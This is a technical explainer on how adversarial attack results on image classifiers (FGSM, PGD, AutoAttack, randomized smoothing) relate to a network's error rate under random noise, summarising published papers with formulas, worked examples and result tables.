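# What Adversarial Attack Results Say About a Neural Network's Robustness to Noise

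## Attacks, random noise and what each test measures

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a search for a small change to an input that makes the network give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. An attack on one typically changes many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Noise also changes pixels, but nobody chooses the changes, as when a camera sensor adds grain in poor light or a weak signal garbles part of a picture. An assessor deciding whether to put a model into use may have little more than a report on attacks against it, and must work out from that how the model will behave on noisy inputs.

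Attacks and random noise can have very different effects on the same network. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, attacked several small networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For one network, changes averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training digits to zero. Gaussian noise adds to each pixel an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve. At a standard deviation of 0.1, already larger than the attack's changes, it caused errors on 0% of the digits, and at 0.3 on 4.3%. In another comparison, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of the answers were still correct.

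### The error set and the size of a change

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, describe both tests in terms of the error set, the set of all inputs on which a model gives a wrong answer. An image is a list of numbers, so it is also a point in a space with one dimension per number. That space has 784 dimensions for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. A perturbation is the difference between the original image and the altered one, and it causes a mistake when the altered image is in the error set. Ford and colleagues assume that the altered image keeps the correct label of the original, which is safe for faint grain but doubtful for noise that ruins the picture.

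A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a perturbation. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. If every pixel of an MNIST digit changes by 0.1, the perturbation measures 0.1 in L-infinity and 2.8 in L2, so a size can't be interpreted without its norm. The perturbation radius is the largest change that a test allows. An adversarial example, in the usual narrow sense, is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model get it wrong.

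Attack reports give either accuracy under attack or attack distance. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack at a stated radius. Attack distance is the size of the smallest change the attack found that makes the model misclassify an input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends reporting the mean or median distance for attacks that have no limit on the size of the change, since such an attack should always succeed eventually.

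### Whether an error exists, and how common errors are

The worst-case question about an image is whether any point of the error set lies within the radius. The average-case question is how much of the surrounding noise falls in the error set. Ford and colleagues write the two as probabilities over many images:

- worst case: P[d(x, E) > ε], where x is a clean image, E the error set, d(x, E) the distance from x to the nearest error, and ε the radius;
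- average case: P[x′ ∉ E], where x′ is an image with random noise added.

The second quantity is noise accuracy, the probability that the model stays correct when the perturbation is random. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls it by its more common name, probabilistic robustness, and defines it for a single input as the proportion of random perturbations that leave the answer correct.

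An invented example with two numbers per input shows that attacks and random noise can rank classifiers in opposite order. The noise is spread evenly over a disc of radius 1 around a clean input that two classifiers, A and B, both get right. Classifier A is wrong wherever the first number has risen by more than 0.9, so its nearest error is 0.9 away, and about 1.9% of the noise lands in the thin slice of the disc beyond that distance. Classifier B is wrong only inside a disc of radius 0.02 whose centre is 0.5 from the clean input, so its nearest error is 0.48 away, and 0.04% of the noise lands there. An attack with a radius of 1 succeeds against both. A looks almost twice as robust as B by attack distance, but it fails about 47 times as often under noise.

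Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, object that attack distance conveys little about how prevalent errors are. They prefer to report the probability of an error under an input model, which is a stated distribution of inputs. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving vehicle. Nobody is likely to train one that never errs, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the network is safe enough to deploy.

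The relevance of a model's accuracy on noisy inputs depends on the noise distribution used in the test. Gaussian noise on pixels does not imitate blur, fog, low contrast or compression. Researchers group these natural changes in benchmarks under the name common corruptions. Distribution shift is a broader term that covers any difference between the test data and the data a model receives in use.

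When errors are fairly common, a few hundred or a few thousand random draws give a usable estimate of noise accuracy, but rare errors are harder to measure. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting to estimate such small probabilities. They draw noisy inputs, keep the fraction that comes closest to causing an error, generate new inputs from those, and repeat until some cause errors. Multiplying the fractions gives the probability of an error, so six rounds that each keep a tenth correspond to one in a million.

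### From a single step to PGD

Most attacks use the gradient of the network's loss, as training does. The loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and its gradient gives the direction of change that increases it fastest. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while these attacks keep the weights fixed and adjust the input to raise it.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in one step with the fast gradient sign method:

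x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y the correct label, and ∇ₓL the gradient with respect to the image. The attack moves every pixel by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, with ε at 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images.

One explanation for adversarial attacks is that many tiny changes add up. Take a unit that multiplies each of 784 pixels by a weight of either m or −m and sums the results. If every pixel changes by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 784εm. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the shift in the sum has an expected value of zero and a typical size of 28εm (√784 = 28). The chosen perturbation therefore shifts the sum 28 times as far as a typical random one of the same size. This advantage grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

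A single step is a crude search, because the gradient at the starting image may be a poor guide further out. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the fast gradient sign method aims at speed and not at the smallest possible change. An iterative attack improves its perturbation over many smaller steps. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of their work. It runs as follows:

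1. Start from a random point within the radius around the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the allowed region: under L-infinity, reset any pixel that has gone past the radius to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

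On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 on the brightness scale of 0 to 255, with steps of 2. A pixel that starts at 120 can therefore range from 112 to 128, and a step that would take it to 129 stops at 128.

A more thorough attack finds more errors in the same network. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports a CIFAR-10 model that classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Restarting the attack also lowers accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy was 91.8% after one run of 100 steps and 89.3% after twenty such runs.

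These models had already gone through adversarial training, which means training on attacked versions of the training inputs. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two layers:

minimise over the weights: the average over images of [ the maximum over allowed perturbations δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training then lowers the loss at the point PGD found. Training for noise instead replaces the inner maximum with an average over random δ. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) traces this practice to 1992 and reports that it does not make classifiers sufficiently robust to small perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen the same in a control experiment. Adversarial training cut their network's error rate under the single-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%,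 depending on the kind of noise.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack proves that an error exists, since anyone can run the network on the altered image and see the wrong answer. A failed attack doesn't rule out errors, because a better search might find one. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy, and measured attack distance is an upper bound on the true distance to the nearest error, so both figures can only fall as attacks improve.

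Mądry and colleagues accepted that nobody can be certain an attack has found the worst perturbation, but they thought PGD came close. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) retested many such results with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different loss functions. A third searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The last, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks causes an error.

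Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published models that always give the same output for the same input. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Mądry's CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, so the conjecture held fairly well for its proposers' own network. But it was no guide to other people's defences, including an MNIST model whose accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero.

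Some of the large drops come from gradient masking, which makes gradient-based attacks fail even though small changes to the input can still cause errors. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers, describes a defence published at a leading computer security conference that had 92% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. The attack in its original evaluation raised that accuracy. The speaker changed one character of the code so that the attack followed the gradient in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. Carlini and colleagues therefore give little weight to any evaluation without an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence it tests.

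A lower bound on worst-case accuracy requires a proof. Certified robustness means a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the model's answer, and the share of test images with such a proof is the lower bound. One MNIST model in Croce and Hein's collection has a verified lower bound of 93.32% and an upper bound of 93.96% from AutoAttack, so its true worst-case accuracy lies within a range of 0.64 points. Few attack reports include bounds this tight, and most include no lower bound.

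### Why researchers attack models

Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons for testing a model this way. The first is security, because someone may profit from getting spam past a filter or malware past a detector. The second is to learn how a system behaves in the worst case when its surroundings are random and hard to predict. The third is to compare machines with people, because a classifier that matches human accuracy on ordinary pictures can do no better than random guessing after changes that would not mislead a person.

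For security, small perturbations are often the wrong test. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that most papers on defences test them under rules that match no specific threat. They give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to evade automatic detection. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers do not mind visible changes. Gilmer and colleagues adopt a broader definition of an adversarial example, as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, and ask researchers to state their motive.

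Only the worst-case motive concerns noise that occurs in use. If a capable adversary, free to choose any perturbation, cannot make the system fail, then random noise will not either. Carlini and colleagues call such a result strong evidence against failures from unforeseen randomness. This reasoning holds for perturbations inside the region the attack searched, provided the search was good enough to find an error there if one existed.

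Ordinary noise often falls outside that region. Ford and colleagues calculated that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image an L2 distance of about 5.5. Croce and Hein used a radius of 0.5 in their L2 tests on CIFAR-10, so the noisy images lie about eleven times as far out. Even if a model provably passed such a test on every image, the result would not directly cover the noisy images. To draw any conclusion about them, an assessor needs some account of how the error set continues beyond the radius.

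## From an attack distance to an expected error rate under noise

If a model makes no errors within a region around an image, noise that stays inside that region cannot cause an error. Some noise has a hard limit, such as rounding every pixel to the nearest of 32 evenly spaced brightness levels. This changes each pixel by at most about 4 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, so a network with no errors within an L-infinity radius of 8 steps will classify the rounded image correctly.

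Gaussian noise has no hard limit, but in many dimensions its length is very predictable. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of values in the image, the squared changes add up to about nσ², so the length is close to σ√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is 55.4, and the length varies by only about 0.7σ from one draw to the next. An L2 radius of 0.5 therefore contains typical noise only up to a σ of about 0.009, or a little over two brightness steps. At a σ of 0.01, practically every noisy copy lies outside. An L-infinity radius of 8 steps is similarly restrictive, because the whole image falls outside the region if a single value changes by more than 8 steps. At a σ of 0.0085, this happens in half of all draws.

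### The relation for a flat boundary

For stronger noise, an assessor needs an assumption about the error set beyond the radius. The simplest assumption is that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and compares the sum with a threshold. The error set is then a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of that boundary.

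Let d be the distance from the clean image to that surface. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the surface can carry the image across it. With independent Gaussian noise on every pixel, that part is a single number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, whatever the direction and however many dimensions there are. An error occurs when this number exceeds d. The error rate μ is therefore

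μ = Φ(−d/σ), which is the same as d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear model with an error rate of 1% under noise with σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the input. The typical length of this noise is 0.17 in three dimensions, which is less than the distance to the error, but 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is therefore 24 times as far from the input as the nearest error, even though the model classifies 99% of those copies correctly.

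Someone who has an attack distance and wants an error rate uses the formula in the other direction:

| Noise σ | Typical length on CIFAR-10 | Error rate if d = 0.233 | Error rate if d = 0.465 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 2 in a million | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 1% | 2 in a million |
| 0.2 | 11.1 | 12% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 22.2 | 28% | 12% |

The expected error rate depends only on the ratio of d to σ, and it falls very steeply as the ratio grows. A mistake in d therefore causes a proportionally much larger mistake in the error rate. Suppose the nearest error is at a distance of 0.233, but an attack finds nothing closer than 0.465. At a σ of 0.1, the formula would give an error rate of two in a million when the true rate is one in a hundred. The measured attack distance is an upper bound on the true distance, so even with a perfectly flat boundary the formula gives only a lower bound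 on the error rate.

Average distances can mislead in the same direction. If half the images in a test set are 0.1 from their nearest error and the other half are 0.9 away, the mean distance is 0.5, and at a σ of 0.1 the formula gives an error rate of about 3 in ten million. The actual rate is 7.9%, nearly all of it from the first half, where noise causes an error 16% of the time. Each image's distance therefore has to be converted to an error rate before averaging. Images that the model gets wrong without noise need separate treatment, since their distance to an error is zero.

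### More classes, other norms and correlated noise

For each image, a classifier with ten categories has nine possible wrong answers, each with its own boundary. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) derives the exact noise accuracy of a linear classifier with any number of classes. The formula uses the distance to every boundary and the angles between boundaries, because adding up the nine error rates would count some noise more than once. If all nine boundaries were 0.233 away and at right angles to one another, noise with a σ of 0.1 would cause errors 8.6% of the time, compared with 1% for a single boundary at that distance. An attack distance covers only the nearest boundary, which is another reason to treat the resulting error rate as a minimum.

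To apply their formula to a neural network, Han and colleagues replace each boundary with a flat one, which they calculate from the network's outputs and gradients at the clean image. The approximation gets worse as the noise grows and as the boundaries curve more. It is faster than plain sampling, which needed around 10,000 noisy copies per image to give a stable answer for small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They also show that in high dimensions the formula works for most non-Gaussian noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, because the sum of many small independent amounts approaches a bell curve.

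Many attack reports give L-infinity distances, and converting these requires knowledge of the classifier's weights. For a linear classifier with weights w,

L2 distance = L-infinity distance × ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂ the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio is 1 if the classifier looks at a single pixel and √n if all its weights have the same size. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity distance of 8 steps (0.031) can therefore correspond to any L2 distance from 0.031 to 1.74. At a σ of 0.1 the first implies an error rate of 38% and the second practically none. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, prove that for weights in a random direction the ratio approaches about 0.8√n, which would give 1.39. Real classifiers do not have random weights, so this is only a rough guide.

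Franceschi and colleagues also analyse Gaussian noise in which pixels vary together. For a flat boundary, the σ in the formula becomes the standard deviation of the noise along the shortest path to the boundary. One example is a random brightness shift that moves every pixel by the same amount, again with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the shortest path to the boundary is to brighten the whole image evenly, the relevant standard deviation is 5.54, and a boundary 0.233 away gives an error rate of 48%, compared with 1% for independent noise of the same strength on each pixel. If the boundary runs parallel to the direction of the shift, the shift never causes an error. The same attack distance can therefore correspond to very different error rates, depending on how the pixels vary together.

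### Random noise and the square root of the dimension

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that for any linear classifier, the length random noise can reach before it changes more than a set share of answers is proportional to √n times the distance to the boundary. Here n is the number of input dimensions, and the distance to the boundary is the length of the smallest chosen change that alters the answer. The constant of proportionality depends on the share. For 1%, their bounds put it between 0.31 and 1.07, and the flat-boundary formula gives 0.43.

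The paper also reports results for a linear classifier that separates handwritten 4s from 5s, using MNIST images scaled to a length of 1. The average attack distance was 0.08, while random noise had to reach a length of 0.97 to change 1% of answers. The ratio is about 12, which matches the formula (0.43 × 28). For two polynomial classifiers, whose boundaries can curve, the measured ratios were about 11 and 10.

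Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to curved boundaries, including those of neural networks. They choose a random direction and measure how far an image must move along it before the answer changes. This distance is again on the order of √n times the attack distance, though the multiple varies considerably with the direction. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, √n is about 400, so random noise that changes the answer is clearly visible even where an attack needs only an invisible change.

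The theorem also covers changes that are partly random and partly chosen. Suppose an attacker can use only combinations of m randomly chosen directions, but can pick the worst combination. The smallest change that works is then about √(n/m) times the attack distance. On average, m random directions capture a share m/n of the squared length of the shortest path to the boundary, so a step within them makes only √(m/n) as much progress as a step of the same length straight towards the boundary. If m is 1% of n, the attacker needs a change ten times the attack distance, which may still be too small to notice in a complicated picture. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated this with a perturbation built entirely out of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions. A network classified the perturbed image as a pineapple, although it looked the same as the original image.

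Estimating an error rate from an attack distance depends on the decision boundary being nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature using the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. They find the point where this ball is smallest and define the curvature as one divided by its radius. Their theorem requires that radius to be at least 5n/m times the distance to the boundary, where n is the input dimension and m is the dimension of the random subspace containing the noise. When m is small, the required radius is even larger than this formula gives. If m is 1% of n, the radius must be at least 500 times the distance. For a single random direction (m = 1) on CIFAR-10, it must be more than 15,000 times the distance.

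Curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions, so the evidence comes from two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers. The boundaries looked almost flat except at corners where two of them met, which the theorem allows. A rough estimate from one plot satisfied the theorem's condition when m was a thousandth of n. Purely random noise requires an even flatter boundary, and the plots do not show whether real networks have one.

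Direct measurements agree well with the √(n/m) rule. Fawzi and colleagues attacked 1,000 images on each of four networks, restricting the attack to random subspaces of different sizes. With m at 1% of n, the average change needed to fool the network was between 10.4 and 11 times the attack distance, compared with a predicted 10. Individual images varied more, especially on MNIST, where the standard deviation was about a third of the mean. The smallest subspaces had 1% of the dimensions, so this comparison did not reach the purely random case either.

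### A bound that holds for any error set

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a result with no assumption about the boundary, but it measures distance from a different starting point. Ford and colleagues apply it to the noisy copies of an image. If noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ below one half, then

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

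The right-hand side is the same expression as for a flat boundary. An error rate of 1% at a σ of 0.1 therefore means that at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the error set.

Equality holds when the error set is a half-space. If an error set that contains 1% of the noise is thickened equally on all sides until it contains half, the added thickness is the median distance. A half-space, which has one flat face, is the best case because no other set of the same probability gains noise more slowly as it thickens. If the 1% were split between two half-spaces on opposite sides of the image, both would thicken at once, and together they would contain half the noise at 0.19 instead of 0.23. The more familiar version of this problem, in the plane, is to find the shortest fence around a field of fixed area, and the answer is a circle.

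The inequality does not limit the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of a clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with a σ of 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54 and exceeds 5.71 about 1% of the time, so the error rate is the same 1% as before. The typical noisy copy is 0.17 from an error, as the inequality requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one, about 25 times as far as it would be with a flat boundary. Errors can also be close to the clean image but rarely hit by noise, like classifier B's small pocket of errors in the earlier example. An attack distance from a clean image therefore does not strictly imply anything about the error rate under noise that extends beyond that distance. The link between the two depends on the shapes that error sets have in practice.

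Ford and colleagues calculate that, even at a σ of 0.6, a classifier's error rate in the noise would have to be below one in 10¹⁵ for a typical noisy image to be more than a distance of 5 from the nearest error. Changes of length 5 are barely visible in ImageNet pictures, but a classifier would have to be almost perfect in heavy noise to withstand all of them on typical noisy images.

### How closely networks follow the linear relation

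Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary relation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including ordinarily trained networks, networks trained on images with Gaussian noise, and Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. For each test image, they found the σ at which noise caused errors 1% of the time, then used PGD to look for the error nearest the clean image. For a linear model, that error would be at a distance of 2.33σ.

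Most of the results were close to the linear prediction. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as near as one should expect from the networks' errors in noise, and that explaining them doesn't require any strange property of the boundary. The plotted results are medians over groups of 50 images, so they show the general trend better than they show the formula's accuracy for any one image.

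For one CIFAR-10 image, noise with a σ of 0.05 caused errors about 1.7% of the time. The formula puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.11, and PGD found one at 0.12. Each error that the noise produced was about 2.8 from the clean image, but the average of a large number of them was only 0.33 away and was still an error. Averaging cancels most of the random movement and leaves the push towards the boundary that the errors share.

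An ImageNet photograph of a panda shows why the choice of attack matters. Noise with a σ of 0.08 made the network answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, so the formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that answer succeeded at 0.189, but an attack that allowed any wrong answer succeeded at 0.024, where the network classified the image as an indri, a kind of lemur. Assuming a flat boundary was reasonable for the poodle class, but the boundary with another class was much closer. Distances from attacks aimed at one chosen answer can therefore be far too large for estimating the total error rate.

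The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model departed furthest from the linear relation. Its nearest errors were further away than its performance in noise implied, so applying the formula to its attack distance would underestimate its errors under noise and make it look more robust than it is. Part of the gap could come from PGD missing closer errors. But Ford and colleagues limited the search to a distance of 1, so the plotted distances may understate how far the model was from the line.

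Adversarial training and training on noise both increased the attack distance and the amount of noise a network could tolerate, but adversarial training increased the distance more and noise training increased the noise tolerance more. The training method can therefore change the relation between the two quantities, so one conversion factor won't suit every model. An adversarially trained MNIST model even did worse in noise, although it became more resistant to small changes.

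In a second experiment, Ford and colleagues compared five models with the isoperimetric bound. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy, and took the median distance to an error. These distances were close to the maximum that the bound allows for each model's error rate, so changing the shape of the error set without lowering the error rate could have increased them only slightly. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distances mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

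There is similar evidence from artificial data, where the best possible relation between the error rate and the average distance to the nearest error is known. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) measures both for three networks at various stages of training on points from high-dimensional spheres. All three were close to this optimum, and an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters had much the same relation as a far simpler quadratic one. The error rate here is measured on clean data, not noisy copies, but the result also suggests that the error sets have fairly simple shapes.

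### From noise accuracy to a guarantee

A method called randomized smoothing can also derive a guarantee against attacks from accuracy under noise. It builds a smoothed classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original (or base) classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, proved an early guarantee of this kind. They stress that the noise has to be present when the classifier is in use, since training on noise is not enough by itself. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest radius that accuracy under Gaussian noise can guarantee. If the base classifier gives its most common answer with probability p_A, and p_A is above one half, no change with an L2 length below

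R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. With a σ of 0.1 and a p_A of 99%, R is 0.233, the same distance as in the linear example.

The two results agree because the worst case for smoothing is a half-space. When an attacker moves the image by a distance t, the noisy copies move with it, and some cross into the region where the base classifier gives another answer. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all base classifiers with the same p_A, the one that loses the most correct copies has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. Its share of correct copies falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ). In the example, a move of 0.1 leaves at least 91% of the copies correct, and the correct answer keeps its majority for any move shorter than 0.233.

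The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may still misclassify images very close to the clean one, because a small region of errors has almost no effect on the vote. For a two-class linear classifier, the smoothed and base versions are identical, and R is the exact distance to the boundary. For other classifiers, good noise accuracy in the base classifier does not by itself protect it from attack.

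Sampling puts a practical limit on the radius. p_A is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues replace it with a statistical lower bound, chosen so that the chance of a false guarantee for an image is at most 0.1%. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, the guaranteed radius is at most about 2.5σ. A radius of 4σ requires on the order of 100,000 copies. Their main experiments used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture.

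The amount of computation has remained a problem, and recent work tries to reduce it without changing the basic formula. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling by passing the noise through a locally linear version of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times as fast. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate that certifying the 50,000 images of an ImageNet test set by the original method would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. They train a second network to predict the result of the vote in a single pass, then subtract a safety margin set using separate images. Their certified accuracy is within 0.84 percentage points of that of ordinary sampling, but the guarantee is weaker. It holds with high probability for images from the same distribution as those used to set the margin.

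Smoothing with Gaussian noise works best for L2 distances. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest L-infinity radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for inputs with n values. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) finds the same limit for any method that uses only the probability of a correct answer under noise. The limit arises partly because changing every value by 8 brightness steps gives an L2 length of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 but about 12 on a standard ImageNet picture. Cohen and colleagues could certify only 12% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 3.

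An assessor can convert a smoothing certificate into a minimum noise accuracy without assuming a flat boundary. If an image is certified at radius R with noise level σ, the base classifier must be right on at least Φ(R/σ) of its noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, using a σ of 0.25. On each of those images, the base classifier must have a noise accuracy of at least 97.7%, apart from the small chance of a false certificate. For the 12% of images certified at a radius of 3 with a σ of 1, the minimum is 99.9%. These figures apply only to Gaussian noise at the stated σ and to base classifiers trained on that noise.

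## What a successful attack says about failures in use

A successful attack shows only that an error exists, not how often the model fails, and in many dimensions the range of possible failure rates is enormous. Suppose an attack searches a ball around a CIFAR-10 image and finds an error. If the errors inside that ball form a smaller ball with half the radius, they fill (1/2)³⁰⁷² of the space searched, a fraction with 924 zeros after the decimal point. If they instead cover everything beyond a flat boundary that passes very close to the image, they fill almost half. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) proposes metrics for how many perturbations fool a model, going beyond the usual test of whether one exists.

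### An accurate classifier that is stable in noise and easy to attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, explain how a model can have an error close to almost every input and still hardly ever fail in noise. They begin with a single input and a flat boundary at a distance ε from it. The noise moves the input to a random point in a ball of radius δ, where δ is at least ε. Their first theorem is

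P(the answer changes) ≤ ½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

where n is the number of values in the input. If the noise is ten times as long as the smallest successful attack, the expression in brackets is 0.99. The bound is then 48% in ten dimensions, but about one in ten million in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10.

A second model adds data. Each of two classes occupies a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the balls are 2ε apart, on opposite sides of a flat boundary. When ε is small the balls overlap heavily, so in two or three dimensions the classifier would make many mistakes. In many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre. Nearly every point is therefore about ε from the boundary, on the correct side. The points need not be evenly spread, but their density can be at most A times that of an even spread. Sutton and colleagues prove three bounds:

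- accuracy is at least 1 − ½A(1 − ε²)^(n/2);
- the share of points that an attack of length δ can push into the wrong class is at least 1 − ½A(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2);
- the probability of an error after random noise of length up to δ is at most A(1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2).

With an even spread (A = 1), an ε of 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, the classifier errs on fewer than one point in ten million, yet an attack of length 0.2 succeeds on all but one in ten million. For noise five times as long as that attack, the bound gives an error rate of at most 2.1%, and direct calculation gives about 4 in 100,000. The attack is also easy to find, because the gradient of the loss points straight at the boundary. Further theorems extend the results to other data distributions and to boundaries that are warped versions of a plane.

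The contrast between attacks and random noise depends on a gap between typical inputs and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues show this with two half-balls that meet along their flat faces. As the number of dimensions, n, grows, the points' typical distance from the boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Noise of length 1 then causes an error about a quarter of the time, however many dimensions there are, so a noise test would easily reveal the classifier's vulnerability. If the half-balls are separated by even a small fixed distance, a noise test no longer reveals the vulnerability once n is large enough.

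### Noise tests on images with known errors

Sutton and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real networks. They trained a separate network on each pair of classes from CIFAR-10, from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and from a set of German traffic sign images. They also tested two ready-made ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG19. To attack an image, they computed the gradient once, tried 256 step lengths in that direction, and kept the shortest step that caused an error. For each image where this worked, they drew 2,000 random perturbations and scaled them to various multiples of that step's length.

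| Test images | Attack succeeds | Any error in noise at 2 × attack length | At 5 × | At 10 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST pairs | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic-sign pairs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

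The figures for pairs are medians over several pairs. The noise columns give the percentage of images already fooled by the attack for which at least one of 2,000 noisy copies causes an error. The 40.57% for CIFAR-10 could therefore mean that as few as about one in 5,000 noisy copies of these images causes an error.

That is still far above the theoretical bound. If at most one copy in ten million fails, 2,000 copies should expose an error in at most about 0.02% of images. The attack probably accounts for much of the gap, because it tries only one direction and so tends to overestimate the distance to the nearest error. For one picture of a cat, the attack needed a length of 1.94, and noise ten times as long caused errors in 83 of 2,000 copies. A flat boundary would give that error rate if it were about 0.6 away. On a few images, noise as short as the attack or shorter caused an error, so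 the attack must have missed a closer one.

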